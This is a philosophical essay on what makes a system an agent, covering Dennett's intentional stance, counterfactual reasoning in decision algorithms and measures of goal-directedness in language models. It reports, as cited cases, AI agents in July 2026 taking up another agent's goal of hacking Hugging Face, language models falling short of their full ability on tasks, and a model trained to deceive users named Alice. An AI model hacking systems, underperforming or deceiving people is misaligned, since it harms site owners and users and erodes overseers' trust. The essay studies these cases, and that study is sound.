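In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) described an agent in a simulated world with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program fixes everything that will happen. The agent works out that it would get the fruit if it moved one way and fall if it moved the other, so it moves towards the fruit. Drescher points out that the agent avoids falling because it reasons about falling. The fall never happens, so it can't cause anything, but the agent's calculation about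 the fall helps cause it to move towards the fruit.

This is a good answer to the claim that deterministic agents only seem to choose, but it doesn't settle whether an agent whose choice was always fixed has the kind of alternative that blame requires.

### Which systems qualify

On this view, neither a planet nor a river is an agent. Water runs downhill without comparing one valley with another, so a river that ends in a salt lake instead of the sea hasn't made a mistake.

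An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, but it is a situation-action machine. *The Louse and the Mars Explorer*, a chapter on logic and thinking, uses a thermostat to introduce the idea of describing a system by its inputs and outputs. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too hot. It doesn't work out how cold the room would get if it did nothing. A more elaborate controller might simulate the coming night under several settings and choose the cheapest one that kept the pipes from freezing. That controller would count as an agent on this view, although both devices keep a house warm.

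A typical chess program also qualifies. It lists the legal moves, scores each one and plays the highest-scoring move. McCarthy ascribed a little free will to such a program for this reason, and none to a car. He thought human players go further by also considering their options as a whole. A player may notice that her position is cramped, meaning few of her moves avoid disaster, and try to give herself more room. So agency comes in degrees on this view, and McCarthy thought a really useful robot would need almost as much of it as a person has.

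It is harder to say whether a frog that sees two flies and catches one has compared them. McCarthy suspected that it just reacts, but he described evidence that would change his mind. The evidence would involve an area of the frog's brain that responds differently to the taste of different flies and also becomes active when the frog merely sees a fly. If this area responded to each fly in turn when the frog saw two, and the frog then consistently caught the kind it preferred, McCarthy would accept that it was considering its options.

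### How much do people deliberate?

People sometimes compare options, but perhaps not often. Barta doubted that people fit Salamon's definition, arguing that they often react too quickly for their brains to have represented several responses, evaluated them and compared the results. In some experiments, researchers can predict what someone will do before that person produces a plausible explanation for it. If agents are systems that compute alternatives, people may be agents only some of the time.

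McCarthy accepted much of this. He thought that people usually react directly to the situation, and that we often practise so that we can stop deliberating. Someone learning to drive thinks about when to brake, but an experienced driver just brakes. Solway and Botvinick describe research suggesting that two systems govern reward-based decisions. A habit system stores links between stimuli and responses, shaped by past rewards, while a goal-oriented system selects actions by their anticipated outcomes. This supports the claim that people have the kind of system the view requires, but it also means that this system doesn't control everything they do.

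The difficulty for this view is that "should" applies to habits too. If Maria drives home on autopilot and ignores a red light, she should have stopped, even though she wasn't comparing options. A defender can reply that she was able to compare them, and would have done so if a policeman had stepped into the road, whereas a thermostat can't switch to another way of deciding. I think most defenders would need to give a reply like this, and it changes the view slightly, because an agent is now a system that *can* compute alternatives, even when it isn't doing so.

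Barta's point about invented explanations needs a different answer. Michael Vassar, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, distinguished verbal reasoning, much of which people make up after the fact, from the deliberation that neural algorithms carry out. Maria's account of why she chose the train may be wrong even though her brain did compare the train with the bus. With this distinction, the experiments don't refute the view, but if we can't rely on what people tell us about their own deliberation, we need other evidence that it takes place.

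McCarthy proposed a thought experiment of this kind for apes and hoped that somebody would try it. An ape moves a lever to push a treat left or right off a shelf. The treat bounces off a baffle and goes to either the ape or a rival. With a single baffle, the ape might simply learn which way to push for each setting. So McCarthy proposed six baffles, each with two settings, which gives 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If an ape trains on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, we can reasonably conclude that it can follow the bounces in its head. The design is sensible because it tests the ape on cases for which it can't have stored an answer, though an ape that found some shortcut in the pattern of baffles would also pass.

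### Salamon's puzzle

So far we have assumed that a system can work out what would follow from an action it won't take. Salamon thought this was the most puzzling thing about could/should algorithms. If a deterministic agent is going to do *a*₁, then when it computes what would happen if it did *a*₂, it is computing the consequences of something impossible. What is the right result, and why would a machine do better by computing it?

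The state of the world this morning, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that the robot will use the ramp. If it had used the lift, either the laws would have failed at some point or the world would have been different this morning and at every earlier time. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, argues that standard theories of such conditionals face this dilemma. It seems true that if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated, and that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. But if the laws are deterministic, the standard theories imply that these two claims can't both be true.

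Both options cause problems for an agent that uses the answers to decide what to do. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* discusses someone who can bet that the actual laws of nature are violated. She isn't going to take the bet. But if choosing differently would require a violation of the laws, it seems she would win if she took it, so she appears to have an excellent reason to bet against laws that she knows to be true.

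Gallow's own solution uses causal models, which represent a situation by a few variables and the equations that connect them. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin, and it lands heads. Let *B* be 1 if you bet on heads and 0 if you don't, let *H* be 1 if the coin lands heads, and let *W* be 1 if you win. The equation is

*W* = *B* × *H*.

In fact *B* = 0 and *H* = 1, so *W* = 0. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, we change *B* to 1, leave *H* and the equation alone, and get *W* = 1, which means you would have won. The model doesn't include whatever made you decline the bet, so nothing in it contradicts the change.

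The robot seems able to calculate the result of taking the lift without contradiction because its map represents the ramp, the lift and the gate, but not the circuits that will make it choose the ramp. The planner can put the robot in the lift on the map and follow the consequences. McCarthy similarly says that the results an agent computes for its actions are approximate situations in a theory it uses to make decisions, not complete states of the world. So the robot can calculate that the lift would take 90 seconds without describing an entire universe in which it takes the lift.

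### Why the calculation is useful

The calculation is useful as well as consistent, because the estimate of 90 seconds depends on facts about the lift that remain true whether or not the robot uses it today. If someone closes the ramp tomorrow, the robot will take the lift, and we can check the estimate with a stopwatch. A robot whose estimates were wrong in such cases would choose badly whenever the errors were large enough to change its choice.

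A stored policy could produce the same choices without any such estimates, but it would be very large. Suppose the delivery van's program receives reports on 20 stretches of road, each of which may be clear, slow or blocked. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible reports. A table would need an answer for each one, and someone would have to work out those answers beforehand. A program that searches needs only the map, the travel times and enough computing power to deal with the report that actually arrives. With unlimited memory and time to prepare, a table could replace the search, but real machines and brains have limited amounts of both.

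McCarthy used chess to make this argument. Ken Thompson had built programs that played endgames with five or fewer pieces by looking up each position, but a table for the full game was infeasible. McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program would have to consider alternatives. This now looks too strong, because neural networks can play good chess by evaluating the current position without looking ahead. Training can compress a great many cases into a fairly small rule, so a policy doesn't have to be a list. The argument still explains why search is often worth the extra computation, particularly in situations unlike those the rule was trained on, but it doesn't show that every capable system must search.

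Because the robot acts on estimates, it can also make mistakes. If its map is out of date and the ramp closed at noon, the robot will choose the ramp when, given its own goal, it should have taken the lift. The trivial goal that we gave Mars did not allow for such mistakes. But this kind of "should" is still narrower than the one we use about people. If Maria has correctly worked out that an evening at home would please her more than visiting her sick uncle, then she should stay at home according to her ranking. Someone who says that she should visit him anyway must be appealing to reasons that the ranking leaves out.

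### What the agent should hold fixed

Someone has to decide what goes into a causal model before it can be used to calculate what would happen. Salamon asked whether there is more than one natural way to calculate what "would" happen, and Newcomb's problem suggests that there is. In Drescher's version, one box visibly contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If your model holds the contents fixed, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains. If your model lets the prediction vary with your choice, taking only the opaque box gets you $1,000,000, while taking both gets you $1,000.

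Drescher argues for letting the prediction vary. He says that in a deterministic universe, we can define a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if the laws lead from its state then to his right hand being up now. If he wants the past to have had this property, he only has to raise his hand. He thinks he has as much choice about the property as about his hand, even though raising his hand doesn't change or cause the past. Many people will conclude that he has only learned something about the past. Drescher admitted that a convincing case would need a theory of what would be true if an agent acted differently, and that his talk didn't provide one. So proponents of the view can say that agents compute what would follow from their options, but they can't yet say in every case what a correct computation is.

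### An agent that knows too much about itself

The robot could ignore the causes of its own choice because they weren't on its map, but a program that can read its own code might not be able to. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, which its author published without endorsing it, argues that a decision algorithm can't in general know its choice in advance. For any subroutine that predicts choices, we could build an algorithm that runs it and then does something other than what it predicts, as Ismael's lamp does. However, a commenter on the post pointed out that we can still work out the behaviour of many particular algorithms, and an agent might be one of them.

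The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent whose goal is to get as much money as possible can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It has access to its own code and decides by looking for proofs about what it would get. If it proves that taking the $5 would get it more than taking the $10, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the statement *S*: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." Suppose the agent can prove *S*. It will then take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of *S* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So if *S* is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this too. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*. With enough time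 to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, even though everything it has proved is true.

The commenter on *Initial Thoughts* described one remedy, the chicken rule, in which the agent acts contrary to anything it discovers about its own behaviour. If it proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10. So as long as its reasoning is consistent, it never finds such a proof, and it can't dismiss the $10 on the grounds that it won't take it. The rule keeps the agent ignorant of its choice while it is deciding, as the simple planner already was.

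Another remedy is for the agent to imagine that it had different code. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explains that if an agent knows its code returns one action, a world in which the same code returns another is logically incoherent. But the discussion of the paper includes a case in which imagining different code leads to a bad choice. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always yielded 10, while going right would yield 5. The most probable world in which its code makes it go right may be very different from ours. Perhaps such choices rarely arise there, and going right usually yields 100. An agent that relied on that world would go right and get 5 instead of 10.

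Mars can't make this kind of mistake, because it doesn't estimate anything. People seldom make it, since nobody can deduce their next choice from a description of their own brain. The mistake is a more practical concern for someone who wants to build an agent that can read its own code.

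## The view that agency depends on which description predicts best

In Daniel Dennett's account of belief and desire, a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent is a good way to predict it. People often do this when they play chess against a computer. They guess its next move by asking what it is trying to do, and they don't need to know whether it compares moves before choosing one.

### Three ways to predict a system

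Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we predict from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as astronomers do with Mars. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its makers intended. We can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing what is inside it, although we will be wrong if it is broken. *Dennett's Ark*, a review of his work in the London Review of Books, gives the computer as another example of something we can predict this way.

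In the intentional stance, we work out what a system ought to believe and want, given its position. We then predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do. Suppose Maria wants to be at work by nine and has heard that her usual train isn't running. She should leave early and catch the bus, so we predict that she will.

Here we use a directive "should" as a step towards a prediction. This step is useless for Mars, because astronomers don't predict its path by asking what it has reason to do. So Dennett has a fairly direct answer to the parity claim. But his answer covers only the "should" that follows from someone's own beliefs and desires. It doesn't settle whether Maria should want to see her sick uncle.

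Dennett saw that the strategy seems to work on everything. He imagined treating a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Given those beliefs and desires, the lectern ought to stay put, and it does. He excluded the lectern because the attribution adds no predictive power. We already knew it would stay there, and we made up the beliefs and desires to fit. This is his response to trivial interpretations, and it also applies to Mars.

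*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses Dennett's verdicts on a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly, so the stone is not an agent.

Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. We can describe it by a rule, "if the room is too cold, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the room close to the set temperature". The two descriptions are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case. People who think that an agent must compute alternatives would not count it as one.

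The intentional stance is especially natural for game-playing computers. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays go at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it is easy to describe the network as wanting to win.

### An observer who needs no goals

If agency depends on what helps us predict, it may only reflect our own limitations. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human affairs particle by particle. They see clouds of particles instead of brokers and bids, yet they know days in advance what ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the Dow Jones average. They never treat anyone as having beliefs or goals, so it seems that, for them, we would no more have beliefs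 than a thermostat does.

Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. Suppose a broker orders 500 shares. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with many other movements, by phoning instead of typing or by using different words, and the market would have reacted the same way. The Martians could calculate the result in each of these cases, but they wouldn't see that he ordered 500 shares in all of them.

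He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear a woman on the phone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside the house and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and does not know how the human managed without one.

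This shows that the intentional stance is efficient, but a critic can reply that efficiency matters only to creatures who find physics hard. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found or needs that description. For example, a string of 1,000 digits might consist of "01" repeated 500 times. That short description is true of the string even if someone with a perfect memory doesn't need it.

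In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one view, whether someone has a belief is a matter of internal fact, like whether she has a virus. On the other, it is more like whether she has style or talent, which seems to depend on who is judging. Dennett tries to keep something from both views, arguing that belief is an objective phenomenon but that we can discern it only from the intentional stance.

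The orbit of Mars is also a real pattern, since a few numbers and the law of gravitation replace a long table of positions. But this short description doesn't mention a goal, and adding one would only make it longer, whereas including a goal shortens the description of the broker's behavior.

### Testing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A program estimates whether the path looks more like that of an agent or a device, meaning a system described directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, so the estimate applies to the path and not to whatever produced it.

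The device models are simple reactive rules. A rule sets the next move according to what is in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) and its last move. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion. The researchers also allow for rules that don't always give the same move. Rather than pick one rule, they average the predictions of all of them, and this average is the device mixture. If the triangle has been in a situation *N* times and made a certain move *n* of those times, the mixture gives that move a probability of

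(*n* + 1) / (*N* + 4)

the next time. In a new situation every move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has turned left all five times it met a wall in a given situation, the probability of another left turn is 6/9.

In each agent model, the agent's goal is to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. For each goal, the program calculates the best moves from every square. It assumes the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since ε is not known in advance, the program averages over all its values from 0 to 1, and then over the four goals.

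Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps towards the red balloon, and each step is the only best move. An agent with this goal and a given ε takes this path with probability (1 − ε)²⁰, which averages to 1/21 over all values of ε. The red balloon has a prior weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of at least 1/84. Guessing each move at random would give it about one in a trillion.

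Finally, the program gives "agent" and "device" a prior probability of 1/2 each and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = *M*(agent) / [*M*(agent) + *M*(device)],

where *M* is the probability that each mixture gives to the path. The results appear as negative log likelihoods. This is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds with equal priors |
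|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 944 to 1 for agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Random movement | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

On the straight path to the balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The device mixture gave the path a probability of about 1 in 77 million, and the agent mixture gave it about 1 in 82,000, which is *e*^6.85, or about 944, times as high. With equal priors, the probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 944/945, or 99.9%. In the terms of *Real Patterns*, a description that makes a path more probable allows a shorter code for it, and here including the goal shortens the code by about ten binary digits.

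The triangle that takes 66 steps still counts as an agent, even though it wastes nearly half of them. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the poor route. Under this method, a system can therefore count as having a goal without being good at achieving it.

Someone watching the triangle follow the walls might say that it wants to avoid them. But a short rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right", predicts its path very well, and none of the four goals does. (The paper's table gives the difference for this path as 17.24, which doesn't match its own likelihoods. The smaller figure would still mean odds of about 31 million to 1 for a device.)

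The random path shows that the method can favor a description that predicts worse than chance. Guessing each of the path's 100 moves with probability 1/4 gives a negative log likelihood of 138.6, which is better than either mixture achieved. The program still reports odds of 12 to 1 for a device because it compares only two descriptions, and the device description predicts slightly less badly. So we need to check both the odds and how well the favored description predicts.

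### How the verdict depends on the observer

The researchers call their definition of agency relative and the resulting probability subjective. An observer need not start with equal priors. If she expects one moving object in a thousand to be an agent, she starts with odds of 999 to 1 against agency. After seeing the triangle go straight to the balloon, she would still think it slightly more likely to be a device than an agent. After seeing the 66-step path, she would put the odds at about 98 to 1 in favor of an agent.

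The choice of goals can matter much more. In one trial, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but changes course before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49 on this path. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.14, and the odds favor a device by about a trillion to 1. If agents may occasionally switch goals, the agent mixture scores 30.30 on the same path, and the odds favor an agent by about 700 trillion to 1.

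One way to try to avoid such choices is to consider every possible program and give simpler ones more weight. A standard weighting gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. But one possible device is a program that contains a planner and a goal, and does whatever an agent with that goal would do. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed this fixed limit, however long we watch.

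Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions for computing time as well as length, so that a device with a planner inside it incurs a large penalty. But the agent description includes planning without any penalty, so everything may now look like an agent. They propose to compensate by penalizing agents twice for the length of their goals. This is workable, but the observer chooses the penalties, and for borderline systems that choice may determine whether the system counts as an agent.

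### Measuring a mouse's interest in cheese

This view has become practical because people want to know how far AI systems pursue goals. An old objection is that only a program's operator has goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts this for calculators and compilers but thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Levine points out that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which came from another AI agent rather than a person.

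In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues based a measure directly on Dennett's idea. By their measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising some utility function. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a row, with cheese on its left or its right. It sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time.

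To make a prediction from the goal alone, they need to know how good the mouse is at pursuing it. So they consider every level of success, and for each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the policy has the form

P(towards the cheese) = *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β),

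where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always succeeds. The best prediction for this mouse has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8.

The score compares this prediction with a coin toss. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, against ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the coin, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse would score 0 if it moved at random or if its choices made no difference to whether it got cheese. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the sign of the utility function doesn't affect the measure.

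MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind. The score fell towards zero as they made the policies more random. It also fell when they made the goal area larger, even though the policies were still optimal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it.

This measure doesn't explain why we treat Mars differently. It compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare them with a rule's predictions. Suppose we treat each day's motion of Mars as a choice and allow a utility function that rewards being in the right place on the right day. That function would predict the orbit perfectly, so Mars would get the maximum score. Dennett would answer that Newton's law predicts the orbit just as well and more simply, but the measure doesn't compare the goal with Newton's law.

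MacDermott and colleagues recognise that trivial interpretations would give every deterministic policy the maximum score for its own actions, so they say that scoring a language model by its own text would be uninformative. They suggest measuring goals over other variables, such as the states of the world that the actions affect, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. The first remedy wouldn't be enough for Mars, but the second might be, because a list of the right places for every day is very long, although a short rule generates it.

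### Do language models try as hard as they can?

For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a different measure. They object that earlier measures tend to confuse goal-directedness with ability. A weak chess player may be trying as hard as a grandmaster. So they ask how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

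Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model that fully used its abilities would build an 18 cm tower. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3.

The models worked with three, four or five imaginary blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers that were as equal as possible. In a third, it had to build the two towers as well, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined the other three.

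To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of the same size but always picked the blocks it thought highest. The simulation showed how high the model's towers would be if it measured as carefully in the full task as in the simple one.

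The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure several times, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but most models fell short. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

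The models ranked similarly across the four tasks and in a separate test of how willing they were to rebuild a tower of 15 blocks that kept collapsing. This is useful evidence that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. But these models are now old, and the results may not hold for newer ones. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, since its training may have given it other goals, such as finishing quickly.

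Everitt and colleagues' score depends on the goal in the prompt, so it can't establish that a model is an agent. A calculator that adds long columns as reliably as it adds two numbers would presumably get the maximum score. The score measures something closer to effort, or what we'd call effort in a person.

### The measures of 2026

The most developed successor is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, try to reach a goal square in mazes of different sizes. It made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes. Its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. A model that had only learned to favour certain directions should have done worse on some of these versions.

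They then added a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress. This matters for Dennett's view because "it wants to reach the goal square" no longer predicts everything the model does, and we predict better if we add that keys attract it.

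The intentional stance also requires attributing beliefs to a system, and a system may fail because its beliefs are wrong. The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were right about roughly 70% of the squares. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the reconstructed map. The model often seems to have been heading for the goal but mistaken about the maze's layout.

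That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also lets more moves count as correct. When they altered the model's activity at single layers, its choices didn't change, so they couldn't show that the map they had found guided its choices.

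Others have proposed scoring agency on several scales. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, draw on legal and philosophical criteria for intent and propose rating AI systems for purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. They say they are measuring a pattern of behaviour, not consciousness. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their test gives a system 0 for purpose if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate its goal but is easy to divert, and 2 if it keeps its goal within a single context.

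*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) treats a low score on its own criteria as a sign that the intentional stance will predict poorly. This hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would require using the intentional stance to predict the behaviour of low-scoring and high-scoring systems and comparing its accuracy. Without such a test, the criteria are only a list of features that remind us of agents, with no established link to predictive success, which is Dennett's reason for caring about them.

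Predicting behaviour well on a few tasks may not show whether it comes from a purpose or a reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. It may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. We could test this by seeing whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice could also be either trying to deceive or acting on a trained reflex, though a reflex seems more likely. The researchers recommend varying the circumstances, but they think the facts might not settle what current language models believe and want.

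### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score only shows how well some formal model fits a system and so reflects the modeller's assumptions as much as the system. The title uses a phrase from Dennett's story about the Martians.

One of their arguments concerns how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just anything that stops its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to keep it from another mouse. To measure how far the mouse pursues "the goal", we have to write down one of these, but we can't tell which from its run to the cheese.

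They also object that the models behind these measures have a single agent in surroundings that don't make decisions. With two mice, the best move for each may depend on what the other will do. If one sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods for such cases exist, but the amount of calculation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

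They think looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect the same trace of a goal in every network. But Arghal and colleagues studied the activity of one network rather than the weights of many, so the experiment doesn't show that their approach must fail.

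The best reply grants that every measure depends on a framework. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the platform, we can't pick whatever speed we like. Similarly, once Orseau and colleagues had chosen their devices, goals and priors, the system's path determined the result, which didn't always favour a description in terms of goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard can respond that the choice of framework is the whole problem, and the triangle that switched balloons seems to support them. But that case also shows how people can settle such a disagreement. The description of the triangle as an agent that may change its mind scored 30.30, compared with 64.49 for a device and 92.14 for an agent with a fixed goal (lower is better). Someone who had considered only the last two descriptions would have called the triangle a device. On seeing the first score, she would have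 a reason to change her mind, because it is better by the standard she was already using. Her first answer was wrong because she had left out a good hypothesis, which can happen in any science.

We can treat much of the problem about specific goals the same way. If we replace the cheese with yellow plastic, we learn whether the mouse wants cheese or something yellow. If we test the mouse just after it has eaten, we learn whether it was only hungry. There will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested, but this is also true of people. We may know that Maria wants a glass of wine without knowing whether any wine would do. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, Dennett can say there is no further fact about which goal the agent has.

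This part of the reply is weaker when we want to know what a language model is aiming at, because safety may depend on distinctions that nobody has thought to test. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. Dennett narrows these down by assuming that the system is fairly rational, which usually works for people. It is less clear how rational we should assume an unfamiliar machine to be.

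Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as useful tools, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. So the disagreement is partly about the word "objective". If a measurement is objective only when it needs no framework, they are right, but then measurements of speed aren't objective either. For the original question, the contrast between Mars and Maria only has to hold across a wide range of reasonable frameworks, and it seems to, since attributing wants to Mars doesn't improve anyone's predictions about it.

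A harder problem is that Dennett's view contains two tests that can give different answers. Under the first, a system has a goal if attributing the goal predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. Under the second, the attribution only has to pick out a real pattern, even if a better physicist could do without it. Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-following triangle seems to lose its agency once we describe it with a simple rule. Suppose biologists found an equally simple rule for everything a certain beetle does. By the first test, either the beetle would stop being an agent when they found the rule, or it had never been one. By the second, it could still have goals, because "it looks for food and avoids light" would still be a short and true description. Dennett needs the second test to say that people have goals even if Martians could predict us from physics alone,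 but he needs something like the first to deny that a lectern has goals.

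## The view that a goal requires error and correction

Barta held that a planet "should" move according to the laws of motion. Another participant in the 2009 thread replied that this leaves out the idea of an error. If they couldn't push the planet off a collision course, they said, it would hit the Earth, but that wouldn't mean it should hit the Earth according to their own preferences. A system tries to satisfy a preference as far as it can, and it may fail. Barta answered that the planet also does the best it can within its constraints.

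The problem with this answer is that the constraints include everything that physics fixes. If a passing star dragged Mars out of the solar system, the new path would obey the law of gravitation as exactly as the old one, and Barta would have to say that Mars was still doing what it should. But if Maria gets on the wrong train, she has made a mistake, even if the state of the world yesterday determined that she would board it.

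Some people think that a system has a goal only if it can fall short of it. They usually add that the system must tend to correct itself when it does. They then have to explain what determines whether it has fallen short. Engineers building self-steering machines in the 1940s gave an influential answer.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. This work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

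Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that all machines are purposeful. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement doesn't lead to any particular final state. Someone can fire a gun for a purpose or at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose built into how it works. It picks up signals from the ship, and if it is pointing too far to the left, the error turns it to the right. They call this negative feedback, meaning that the margin of error controls what the machine does next.

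They thought that people work similarly. When we lift a glass of water to drink, we choose the purpose, not the muscle contractions. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may swing the glass further and further from side to side as it approaches the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects swings in the same way. We can still tell that the patient was trying to drink, even though he failed.

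None of this conflicts with determinism. The torpedo turns because of the direction it is pointing in now, so explaining the turn by its goal does not require a later event to cause an earlier one. Scientists had become suspicious of teleology, or explanation by purposes, largely because it seemed to require this.

The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, found the definitions too loose. The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, which includes a static object with other things moving around it. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite "correlation" with something else, but doesn't define "correlation". Taylor noted that the word ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that he seemed to object to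 almost everything in their paper.

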